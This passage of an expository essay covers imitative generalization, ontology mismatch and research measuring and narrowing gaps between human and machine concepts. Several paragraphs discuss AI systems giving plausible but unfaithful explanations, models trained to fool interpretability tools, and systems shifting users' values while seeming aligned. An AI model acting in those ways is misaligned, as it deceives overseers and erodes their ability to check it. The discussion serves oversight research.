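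Even so, they think the strategy could fail, because "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent is the procedure that trains most neural networks, by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce their errors. It can make any adjustment that helps, whether or not a person could make sense of it, while people doing science add only what they understand. Some knowledge may be much easier to put into a network than into a person. A future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might cost far less to train than a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A developer who could afford only the first would have predictions that nobody understood.

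This counterexample doesn't show that people would usually fall behind. Christiano and colleagues want methods that hold in the worst case, so one side proposes a strategy, the other looks for a plausible situation in which it breaks, and one such situation is enough to reject it. People also don't need to learn everything in the predictor's model. One fact about transistors might be enough to expose the attack, and it would be much easier to teach than the whole model, but it's hard to know in advance which fact people will need.

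### Searching for a hypothesis that people can use

If explaining a trained network is too expensive, developers could instead search directly for an explanation that people can use. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, which Christiano and colleagues consider next and describe as even more speculative. Suppose that developers have a set $D$ of photographs $x$ with correct labels $y$, and want to label new photographs of a different kind. A hypothesis $z$ could be a set of written instructions for telling breeds of dog apart. People make two judgements about it: how plausible $z$ is before they look at the data, and how likely label $y$ is for photograph $x$ if $z$ is true. Training then looks for the hypothesis with the best total score:

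$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z}\Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

The subscript $H$ marks a human judgement. People can't rate every hypothesis against every photograph, so developers train models to imitate their ratings and use those models in the search. People then use $z^{*}$ to label some of the new photographs, and another model learns to imitate those labels. That model doesn't have to generalize to a new kind of photograph, because people have already labelled examples of that kind.

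Suppose we have ten labelled photographs of dogs, with every husky on snow and all the other dogs on grass. The table gives invented ratings for three hypotheses, with natural logarithms.

| Hypothesis $z$ | Prior plausibility | Probability of the correct label, per photograph | Log of prior | Log of fit to 10 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.61 | −1.05 | −2.66 |
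| A husky is any dog on snow | 0.0001 | 0.99 | −9.21 | −0.10 | −9.31 |
| A husky is some kind of dog | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.11 | −6.93 | −7.04 |

The snow rule fits the photographs best, because snow is easier to recognise than a breed. A method that selected only for fit would choose this rule and then mislabel huskies on grass. The third hypothesis is almost certainly true, but people who use it still have to guess. The first hypothesis is the best choice when both judgements count.

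Bad data can still outweigh people's judgement. Each further photograph of the same kind raises the snow rule's total by $\log(0.99/0.9)$, or about 0.095, relative to the first hypothesis. The snow rule's disadvantage in plausibility is 7.6, so it has the higher total after 80 photographs. If people who assumed the snow rule gave the correct label for a husky on grass a probability of 0.01, one such photograph would help the first hypothesis as much as about 47 of the others help the snow rule. Common sense about huskies therefore delays the mistake, and more varied photographs would correct it.

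A sentence is enough for people to identify huskies because they see dogs easily, but it's far from clear what text would let someone predict how a protein folds. One alternative is to let $z$ be a neural network with notes attached, such as "this unit detects dog ears". A blind person could then label photographs by reading which units were active, without calculating anything from pixels. People would judge whether the notes fit the network's structure. If the unit marked "husky" responded whenever the unit for snow did, with no contribution from ears or fur, they could tell the note was wrong.

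The notes would have to cover most of what the network does, so $z$ might be about as large as the network. People would then need AI assistants to find the relevant parts. Someone who labels correctly only while an assistant looks up each step is using a concept they haven't learned.

Christiano and colleagues' own counterexample is an ontology mismatch, where a system models the world in terms that don't translate simply into human ones. The hypothesis that best predicts the vault's video might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could adopt it, predict the video perfectly, and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code for a simulation we live in. Working out the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might locate ourselves in it within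 a few years. They suspect the correct match would be obvious once someone found it, but they have no general method for recognising it. People who learn a machine's concepts may therefore still need someone to connect those concepts to the ones they started with.

### Durable knowledge and passing quirks

Slow human learning matters less if what people learn stays useful. A regularity in proteins remains true after a company replaces the model used to find it, while a quirk specific to that model disappears with it. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, it is still an open question whether different networks tend to learn similar features, so people can't assume that effort spent on one model will carry over to the next.

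Some machine-only behaviour isn't worth imitating. Hewitt and colleagues mention that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response. Engineers need to know about this mainly so they can fix it. The case for expanding human knowledge applies only to machine concepts that reveal something about the world.

Even those must be within the learner's reach. Hewitt et al. and Schut et al. both borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone of tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. This was another reason to work with grandmasters. Teaching will therefore favour concepts close to existing human ones, and the strangest concepts, which might matter most for oversight, will be the hardest to teach.

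### Whether the teacher can be trusted

Christiano and colleagues assumed honest assistants because they were looking for a failure that would remain even then. In practice, making assistants honest is a large part of the problem. Developers might reward a system for accurate forecasts and for explanations that sound right to people, but neither reward requires the explanation to match how the system made the forecast. Imitative generalization is stricter. People have to make the predictions themselves using $z$, so a hypothesis that only sounds good will score badly. But it can test $z$ only where somebody knows the right answer. A misleading hypothesis could do well on all of those cases and fail on the others, as the human simulator does.

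Interpretability tools don't remove the risk either. Olah and his co-authors warned that training a model to look good in such a tool may produce one that fools the tool. People can mislead with partial explanations too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which falsely told a committee of the UK House of Lords in 2023 that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. An overseer who has learned a few of a model's concepts may feel they understand it, and may be easier to reassure than someone who knows they don't.

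Chess is a good place to start learning machine concepts because a student who doubts a teacher's idea can test it against a strong engine. Someone learning a machine's concept of a stable economy would have to wait years to find out whether it was right, and might never get a clear answer.

### New concepts and old values

De Blanc observed that people face ontological crises too. Someone may value other people because they have souls, then stop believing in souls. In principle, that value no longer applies to anything. Most people in this position still care about others, which suggests that human values are more robust than a goal defined over the states of a model. But nobody can be sure in advance which values will survive a change in beliefs.

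Suppose a hospital uses a system that predicts which patients will be alive in a month, and trains its nurses to think about patients in the system's terms. The system has no variable for dignity, because dignity didn't help predict survival. Nurses who adopt its terms might gradually come to treat dignity as a vague, old-fashioned idea. That would be a mistake, because a model built for prediction leaves out whatever doesn't help it predict, even if it matters for other reasons. The nurses would do better to add the system's concepts to their own than to replace their own.

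In the same hospital, influence could be mistaken for alignment. Suppose that nurses agree with 60% of the system's recommendations in January and, after a course on its concept of an urgent case, with 90% in June. They may have learned to spot patients who are about to get worse. They may also have come to care less about things that the system doesn't measure. Either change would raise the agreement rate, and a developer who trained the system to increase agreement would reward both. This problem could not arise in the robot-scout game because the commanders' priorities were fixed.

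Neither set of preferences is automatically the right standard. The hospital would count every useful lesson as interference if it judged by the nurses' views in January, and would approve of any manipulation that worked if it judged by their views in June. As a partial check, the nurses could write down in January which outcomes they care about, then see in June whether the new concept helps them predict those outcomes. If agreement has risen but prediction hasn't improved, their priorities have probably shifted, though this check can't show whether they shifted for good reasons.

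Learning machine concepts also takes work, which can fall on the wrong people. A company that could have built a clearer system might sell an obscure one and offer training courses, then blame accidents on users who hadn't taken them. The people most affected often have no chance to learn the concepts, as with the pedestrian killed by Uber's self-driving car. This objection doesn't rule out all learning by people, but it does affect who should do it. Developers, auditors and specialists who choose to rely on a system can reasonably take on the effort, but a system that acts among the general public has to work with the concepts the public already has.

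### Dividing the work between people and machines

Neither direction is enough alone. A system that can report only in human terms may leave out what people most need to know, as with the robot in de Blanc's corridor, while people who adopt a machine's terms may lose track of the diamond. The two efforts can also help each other. A system with a good model of what a nurse already understands can choose a concept the nurse is ready to learn and use that understanding to explain it. A nurse who has learned to recognise a new warning sign can ask the system better questions and give it more exact instructions.

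Who should adapt when the two sides disagree plausibly depends on the kind of concept. People decide what value terms such as "fair", "cruel" or "consent" mean, and machines have to learn them. Neither side has authority over empirical regularities, so each should learn the ones the other finds. If the hospital's system discovers that a certain combination of blood pressure and breathing rate comes before a sudden collapse, the nurses should learn to recognise it. If the nurses know that one monitor gives false readings when a patient shivers, the system should learn that. But people should decide how to choose between two patients when there is only one bed.

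The division gives sensible results in these cases, and it explains why AlphaZero's ideas about chess seem welcome while a machine's new idea of fairness would not. It also gives people a reason to keep checking what they learn, since the system has authority only over claims that people can test against evidence.

But many important words combine facts and value judgements. "Urgent" depends on how fast a patient is getting worse, which is a fact, and on how bad each outcome would be, which is partly a value judgement. "Healthy", "risk" and "harm" are similar. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the related point that the same data can lead to different conclusions under different definitions of fairness. For some of these words, people could separate the two parts. With "urgent", the system could estimate the chance that a patient will collapse, and people could decide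 what chance justifies moving the patient. For other words, such as "cruel", it's hard to say what the purely factual part would be.

Discoveries can also change which cases a value covers. Suppose a system found a pattern of brain activity showing that some patients whom doctors believed to be unconscious were in pain. The value, that pain matters, would still come from people, but the machine's concept would change whom it covers. Few people would want to keep excluding these patients just because humans drew the original boundary. A rule that machines must never alter the meaning of value terms would prevent this kind of moral progress, but letting them do so freely would allow a system to change what people care about by redescribing the cases.

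Even empirical concepts involve a choice of purpose, because a concept has to help with some task and people choose the tasks. A system trained to predict hospital costs will find different regularities from one trained to predict suffering. Both sets of regularities could be perfectly accurate, but a nurse who learned only the first would still adopt a view of what is worth noticing.

Finally, somebody has to decide which terms count as factual. When a supplier sets a threshold for "high risk", it decides how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case. If it presents that threshold as a discovery about patients, nurses who learn the term won't know that the supplier made a choice.

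## Measurements of how far human and machine concepts differ

The case for moving concepts between people and machines, in either direction, assumes that their concepts differ. Most methods for measuring this difference measure representational alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. The paper surveys cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, where researchers had developed similar methods under different names. Some of this work measures how well two systems agree, some builds a shared space for comparing them directly, for example by projecting images and text into the same dimensions, and some retrains one system to bring it closer to the other.

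Researchers usually measure agreement by showing people and models the same items, without changing either. The two representations are hard to compare because they have no units in common. A network might represent a dog with 2,000 activations, and nobody can list the corresponding numbers in a person's head.

### Comparing similarities between items

Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing relations between items. The researcher finds out how similar each pair of items is for each system. For people, the similarities might come from ratings, and for a network from how close the two lists of activations are. The score is then the correlation between the two sets of similarities. Three items give three pairs:

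| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| dog and wolf | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| dog and toy dog | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| wolf and toy dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The ordinary correlation between these columns is 0.16. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the pairs, is 0.5, because people and the model both put wolf and toy dog last. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it. Real studies use far more items. THINGS, a widely used collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects, has 1,717,731 possible pairs of objects.

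People can't rate that many pairs, and they use rating scales differently. The triplet odd-one-out task is easier because a participant only has to look at three pictures and pick the one that doesn't belong. Researchers get a model's choice by finding its most similar pair and taking the remaining item as the odd one out. In the table, people find the dog and the wolf most alike, so they pick the toy. The model's most similar pair is the dog and the toy, so its choice is the wolf.

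People give varying answers to the same triplet, so researchers convert similarities into probabilities. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, use this rule, where $S$ is the similarity of a pair:

$$P(\text{toy is odd}) = \frac{e^{S_{\text{dog,wolf}}/T}}{e^{S_{\text{dog,wolf}}/T} + e^{S_{\text{dog,toy}}/T} + e^{S_{\text{wolf,toy}}/T}}$$

The number $T$ controls how random the choices are. If $T$ is 0.3, the human similarities in the table give the toy a probability of 0.67, and the model's give it 0.14. A single answer is weak evidence about which set of similarities produced it, so researchers need many answers, and the THINGS project collected 4.7 million.

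Even a perfect model of human similarity judgments would often be wrong about an individual answer, because people disagree. When 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, the majority vote of 29 of them matched the remaining person's answer 67.8% of the time. Guessing would match that answer a third of the time. A model that scores 60% therefore achieves about three-quarters of the improvement over guessing that anyone could expect.

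### What makes language models more human-like

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave a version of the triplet task to 77 open-weight models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters. They used the names of 128 objects, such as "lion", "banjo" and "car", and asked which of two objects was more similar to a third. (The choice of question matters. With the similarities in the table, people and the model disagree about whether a dog is more like a wolf or a toy dog, but both would say that a wolf is more like a dog than a toy dog.)

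From each model's 35,000 answers, Studdiford and colleagues built a map with 30 dimensions that places similar objects close together. They already had a human map from the THINGS judgements. They rotated, scaled and shifted the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and calculated

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared distance that remains}}{\text{total variation in the human map}}$$

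A score of 1 means that the maps coincide. Models with instruction tuning, a stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, scored significantly higher than those without it ($t = 5.11$, $p < 0.001$). Their maps grouped objects of the same category more tightly. Greater width in some internal components also helped, but neither the number of parameters nor training on images as well as text had much influence.

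Part of the measured benefit of instruction tuning may come from testing models through their answers, because a model that is bad at answering questions will give noisy answers even if its representations are human-like. Studdiford and colleagues checked each map against held-back answers, which makes noise less likely to be the whole explanation. Using answers was reasonable because no general method identifies which activations in a language model carry its knowledge of objects.

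Greater ability doesn't reliably make a model more human-like. Studdiford and colleagues found that no standard benchmark fully accounted for their alignment scores, and Muttenthaler and colleagues reported that more accurate object-recognition models often match human judgements less well.

### When the best fit is the wrong model

Before comparing a model with people, many researchers multiply its activations by a matrix of weights, choosing the weights that best predict human judgements. They do this because a model may have the same information as people but weight it differently.

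Suppose a model has two features, "alive" and "found in homes". A dog has both, a wolf is only alive, and a toy dog is only found in homes. If the model gives "found in homes" twice the weight of "alive", the similarity of dog and toy is $2 \times 2 = 4$ and that of dog and wolf is $1 \times 1 = 1$, so the wolf is the odd one out. People pick the toy. Fitting to human judgments can reverse the weights so that the model picks the toy too, but the human priorities then come from the fitting. A full matrix over 1,000 activations has a million adjustable weights.

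Avitan and Golan tested whether this flexibility obscures real differences between models. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements, then used one model at a time to generate artificial judgements as variable as human ones. They refitted all 20 models to the artificial data and checked which one best predicted judgements about new images. If the method works, the model that generated the data should make the best predictions.

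The model that had generated the data won in fewer than 80% of the simulations, even with millions of judgements, though guessing would have picked it only 5% of the time. The errors were systematic, with some models tending to win on data that others had generated. The test was also easier than comparing networks with people, because the true source was always one of the candidates, whereas probably no candidate network works exactly as people do. Developers who want to build on the most human-like model could therefore choose the wrong one. Comparing models without any fitting preserves the differences between them, but it also makes their predictions of human judgements worse.

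Scores for predicting brain activity may also fail to distinguish between different networks. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared networks with very different architectures by how well they predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques. After training, the networks' scores were nearly the same, with a standard deviation below 0.03.

### Predicting neurons from models, and models from neurons

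In these brain studies, researchers show the same images to an animal and a network. For each recorded neuron, they find the weighted combination of network activations that best predicts its response, then test the prediction on images not used for fitting. Forward predictivity is the share of variation in the neuron's responses to these images that the prediction explains. Reverse predictivity measures how well the neurons predict each unit of the network.

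A simple case shows why both directions are needed. Suppose the brain responds to two independent features, A and B, and a network has units for A, B and a third independent feature, C. The network predicts every neuron perfectly, so its forward score is 100%. The neurons predict only A and B, so the reverse score is 67%. Researchers who ran only the forward test would miss C. A machine-only concept would look roughly like C in this kind of data, although a single unit needn't correspond to a concept.

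*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found this kind of asymmetry by comparing artificial neural networks with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The study used 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, and 300 more in other styles such as outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Models that predicted neural responses well, explaining about 50% of the variation, often contained units whose responses could not be predicted from the neurons.

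One possible explanation is that electrodes record only a small sample of neurons, so the missing information could be elsewhere in the brain. To test this, Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's and found no such asymmetry. This is good evidence of a real mismatch between networks and monkeys, but not direct evidence of one between networks and people. Muzellec and Kar's *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025) also found that the network units that neurons predicted best were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart.

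Individual brains differ, so no model should be expected to match a brain perfectly. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes counting a model as matching the brain when its internal activity differs from an animal's no more than animals differ from one another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) takes a similar approach and maps responses between model and animal in both directions, as it would between two animals.

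Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the asymmetry by changing how a network spreads information across its dimensions. They ranked the independent directions in a layer by how much variation between images each one explained. In a typical layer, the share explained by the direction ranked $i$ falls roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is 1, the tenth direction explains a tenth as much as the first. When it is 1.5, the tenth explains about a thirtieth as much, so a few directions account for most of the variation. They added a penalty during training that pushed $\alpha$ towards a chosen value. They used brain data only after training, to test the networks on 3,200 images and 168 recording sites in macaques.

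With the strongest concentration, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%. They combined the reverse score $R$ with the forward score $F$ in a measure that penalises imbalance:

$$B = \frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

This bidirectional score rose from about 20% to 31%, a reported relative improvement of 55%. The paper describes the loss in forward predictivity as modest, but its formula implies that $F$ fell from around 60% to around 33%. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded summaries of several training runs. $F$ may have started closer to 50%, but the loss would still look substantial.

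A network can also become easier to predict by losing information. In the example with features A, B and C, deleting C would raise the reverse score from 67% to 100% without adding any feature the brain has. Kostousov and colleagues found that their networks used fewer effective dimensions as reverse predictivity rose. If some of the lost dimensions held useful knowledge that people lack, closing the gap this way would discard it. The experiment covered only one type of network, one layer and one set of recordings, so the effect may not hold elsewhere.

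### Reusing a pattern in a new place

None of the scores above test whether a concept helps with new cases, which Schut and colleagues' definition requires. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing how people and four AI models carry a causal pattern from one puzzle to another. Each puzzle has a locked door and seven levers, some of which do nothing. In each attempt, the player moves two levers and then tries the door. The player has 30 attempts to find three solutions.

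In one type of puzzle, a single lever unlocks three others, and any of those three opens the way to the door. In the other type, any of three levers unlocks the same final lever. A new puzzle changes the positions and colours of the levers but keeps the pattern, so someone who has learned the pattern should solve it faster. The table shows the average number of attempts with and without an earlier puzzle of the same type. The human results come from a 2018 experiment.

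| | Without an earlier puzzle | With an earlier puzzle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | −18% (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10% (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +11% (not significant) |

People needed about 9 attempts to find their first solution without an earlier puzzle and 5 with one. None of the models found its first solution significantly faster with an earlier puzzle. Gemini and DeepSeek did find their second solution faster, and Gemini's average fell from 3.3 attempts to 1.1, close to the minimum of one. Gemini could apparently use the pattern once it had learned from a success which lever played which part.

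Some models also did better on one type of puzzle than the other, whereas people solved 65% of each. GPT-5.2 solved all the puzzles in which one lever unlocked three but only two-thirds of the others, and Claude did better on the others. Xiang and colleagues call the gap between people and models qualitative. They think the models rely on habits from their training data and lack an abstract idea of cause that works in either direction.

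The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. People had played the earlier puzzle themselves, whereas the models read a list of its solutions, so practice may explain part of the human advantage. Gemini also had less room to improve because it already needed fewer than half as many attempts as people did. The experiment shows that these models used an earlier example differently than people did, but it is weaker evidence that they lacked the concept. Developers have since released more capable models.

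### Whether the gap will close by itself

If machines come to share human concepts as they improve, deliberate work to align the two, in either direction, becomes less important. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives one reason to expect that they will. According to the hypothesis, many different kinds of mind will arrive at the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's model.

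Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, offers a related account, based on compression, of how people on different continents independently formed a concept of water. Hu considers a way of dividing experience natural if it requires little repeated description. For instance, if we divided a photo album by animal, we could describe each animal's typical features once. If we put the left half of every photograph in one file and the right half in another, we would have to describe the same animal's fur in both files.

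Hu's examples also suggest limits to convergence. A few examples can convey "avocado" to someone who has never seen one, but explaining "horse" to a culture without horses takes much more information. Two parties need little information to agree on a concept when they have had similar experience and have already abstracted it in similar ways. A language model that learns from human writing shares a good deal of experience with people, while AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, shares much less.

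*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as AI models grow, even those trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Its evidence includes the finding that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways.

Researchers often compare vision and language models with a nearest-neighbour measure. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they find the ten closest images in a vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, which would be about 1% by chance.

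Some later work supports convergence. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share a common semantic structure that also reflects fine distinctions in human judgements. Other tests found that the original trend is less general than it looked:

- *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the trend levels off with newer language models, and that neither stronger models nor richer captions close the remaining gap. For a photograph of a car, the vision model found a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same model of car in any pose.
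- *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models has appeared only with the nearest-neighbour measure.
- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models agree most in the layers that process their input, and less in the later steps that turn it into an answer. On another common similarity measure, models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models only 0.612, so a high score can come from a shared architecture and not from anything the models have learned.

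Some of the apparent agreement may also be accidental. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises the concern, as summarised in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that the number of possible spurious correlations grows and may account for some of the reported alignment. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match makes the problem worse. With 20 layers in each model, the reported score is the highest of 400. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this across 204 pairs of models by shuffling which caption goes with which image 500 times and comparing the real score with the scores from the shuffled pairs.

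Even perfect convergence between machines would not show that they had converged on human concepts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the ideal representation proposed by Huh and colleagues reproduces how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose half the photographs in a dataset show wolves, and those same photographs are the only ones with snow. The pointwise mutual information between wolf and snow is then $\log(0.5/0.25) = \log 2$, the same as between wolf and itself, so "wolf" and "snow" are interchangeable in this dataset. Two networks could learn identical representations from it and still call every husky in snow a wolf. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues more generally that correlations cannot determine whether such a representation is about wolves, snow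 or either one. A supporter of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that large models learn from far more varied data.

Hewitt and colleagues call one version of this optimism automatic convergence. Its supporters observe that models once barely wrote a coherent paragraph and now produce good poetry, code and emails, so the overlap between human and machine concepts has grown quickly. They expect larger models and datasets to close the rest of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but that superhuman systems will probably widen it. They also expect quirks such as sensitivity to single meaningless words to persist.

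The reply is right that people can't simply extend the earlier trend. The evidence on scale also gives little support to the idea that machine concepts will automatically converge with human ones, since size barely affected human-likeness among the language models that Studdiford and colleagues tested. But the measurements can't show whether the gap is widening, because nearly all of them use everyday objects and scenes, where people are already experts. They would miss a growing set of machine-only concepts in protein science or chess.

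### Representing a concept and using it

A similarity score describes only the items and the layer that a researcher chose. It doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses that layer's activations, so even a perfect score can't show that the system uses the concepts it represents. For example, a self-driving car whose clear representation of pedestrians had no effect on its braking could score as well as one that stopped for them.

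*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) changes representations in vision and language models and checks the effect on the output. For each word, it finds the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly lines up these directions across models. The paper then takes a word's direction from a text-only model, applies this rotation, and adds the result to the activations for one part of an image in a model that handles both images and text. The model's answer about which object was there changed only for that part of the image.

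This is better evidence of shared use than a similarity score, because it shows that the representation affects the answer. The result is less surprising than it would be in a model trained only on images, since the receiving model already worked with language. Like concept vectors, the method starts from concepts that people already have. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) adds that representational methods in general may measure agreement on concepts that have little effect on how well a system does its task.

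Researchers looking for concepts that only machines have need to start from what the machine does. Schut and colleagues did this by comparing the rank of AlphaZero's representations of its own games with the rank of its representations of human games.

A higher alignment score doesn't always mean a more capable system. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) found a U-shaped relationship between a model's alignment with people and how well it learns a new task from a few examples. Models with very high or very low alignment did better than those in the middle. Making a poorly aligned model moderately human-like could therefore make it worse at learning new tasks.

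## Experiments that train machines toward human concepts

Vision models often represent fine distinctions well but broad similarities badly. Lampinen and Greff (2025) point out in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that a system that can identify hundreds of car models may still miss what a car has in common with an aeroplane. Given pictures of a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out. Most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

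AligNet, a method from Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, retrains vision models so that the similarities between their representations of images match the similarities people see. It starts from the THINGS odd-one-out judgements of 12,340 people. These judgements cover only 1,854 images, and when Muttenthaler and colleagues trained models on them directly, the models overfitted to those images and in almost every case became worse at learning to classify other photographs.

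### From human judgements to a retrained model

AligNet avoids this problem by using a second network, the teacher, to stand in for people. Muttenthaler and colleagues took SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained to match images with text, froze it, and added one adjustable layer on top. The new layer outputs $Wx + b$, where $x$ is the network's list of 1,152 activations for an image. They chose $W$ and $b$ to reproduce how people's answers would divide among the three images, not just which image a person picked. A penalty kept $W$ close to a uniform rescaling, so images that were already close together stayed close. The teacher's agreement with human answers rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Disagreement between people limits any model to about 66.7%.

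Researchers can then apply the teacher to pictures that no participant saw. Muttenthaler and colleagues used it to sort more than a million photographs into clusters of similar images. Ten million times, they drew two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability that each photograph was the odd one out. Drawing all three at random worked consistently worse, probably because three random photographs often have little in common.

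In the last step, other vision models, the students, learn to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For each set of three images, training reduces

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the teacher's probability that image $k$ is the odd one out and $q_k$ is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives the starfish 0.8 and the cat and the fox 0.1 each, while the student gives the starfish 0.2, the cat 0.6 and the fox 0.2. The loss is 0.86. If training moves the student to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.04. Another penalty discourages the student's weights from moving far from where they started, which helps it keep its existing skills.

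Using probabilities also teaches the students which cases are ambiguous. Before training, their uncertainty about broad comparisons correlated weakly or not at all with how long people took to answer them (about 0 to 0.18). After training, the correlations were about 0.5.

### Three levels of abstraction

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new dataset, Levels, to find out which kinds of similarity had improved. It contains odd-one-out judgements from 473 people on three types of triplet:

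- **Coarse-grained:** three images from three different categories.
- **Fine-grained:** three images from the same category.
- **Class-boundary:** two images from one category and one from another.

Five people judged each triplet, and a model is correct if it picks the majority's answer. The human reliability score is how often one person agrees with the majority of the other four. The table's percentages, from before and after AligNet training, come from the supplement to a preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024).

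| Model and original training | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, classifying images | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| ViT-L, a larger version | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa, writing captions | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| DINOv1, unlabelled images | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2, unlabelled images | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
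| SigLIP, matching images to text | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| **Human reliability** | **61.9** | **65.9** | **89.2** |

The coarse-grained scores improved most. The two classifiers had started only slightly above chance (33%) on these, even though they were already good at class boundaries, a task close to their original training. Fine-grained scores improved less and stayed below human reliability, and DINOv1's did not change.

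Every retrained model scored above human reliability on coarse-grained and class-boundary triplets. This is possible because the model only has to predict the most popular answer, while individual people often give a less popular one. Suppose that for every triplet, 70% of people would choose the starfish and 30% the cat. One person would then match the majority of four others about 61% of the time, if we split ties evenly. A model that always chose the starfish would match the majority of five people about 84% of the time, without understanding similarity better than people do. The example also shows that the best possible score can be well above the human one, so the retrained models' 66% to 69% on coarse-grained triplets may be well short of it.

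Human judgements were responsible for only part of the improvement. Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained students to copy the original teacher, which had not been fitted to human data. ViT-B's coarse-grained score still rose from 36.1% to 56.2%, so about 20 of the 32 points it had gained came from copying a better network. The human data mattered more for DINOv2. Copying the original teacher lowered its score from 57.4% to 49.4%, while copying the fitted teacher raised it to 68.6%.

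Another experiment tested more directly what the human data had changed. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared two retrained versions of ViT-B, one with a human-fitted teacher and one without, and found 200 pairs of images whose similarity scores differed most between the two. Both images in each pair belonged to the same category, such as two golf carts. The researchers then asked 49 people to rate how similar the content of each pair was. These ratings correlated at 0.64 with the scores from the version with the human-fitted teacher and at −0.12 with those from the other version, which seemed to depend more on colour and style. This shows that the human data moved the model towards comparing what the pictures were of. It doesn't show that people always compare pictures this way, because the researchers told them to ignore superficial visual features.

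### Effects on other tasks

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether making a model's similarities more human-like hurt its performance on other tasks. They used one-shot classification, in which a model gets a single labelled example of each category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy at classifying pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.

The retrained models also performed better when test images differed from training images. All of them improved on one set of tests in which, for example, a classifier learns "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then has to recognise poodles and German shepherds. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that computers tend to misclassify and people find easier.

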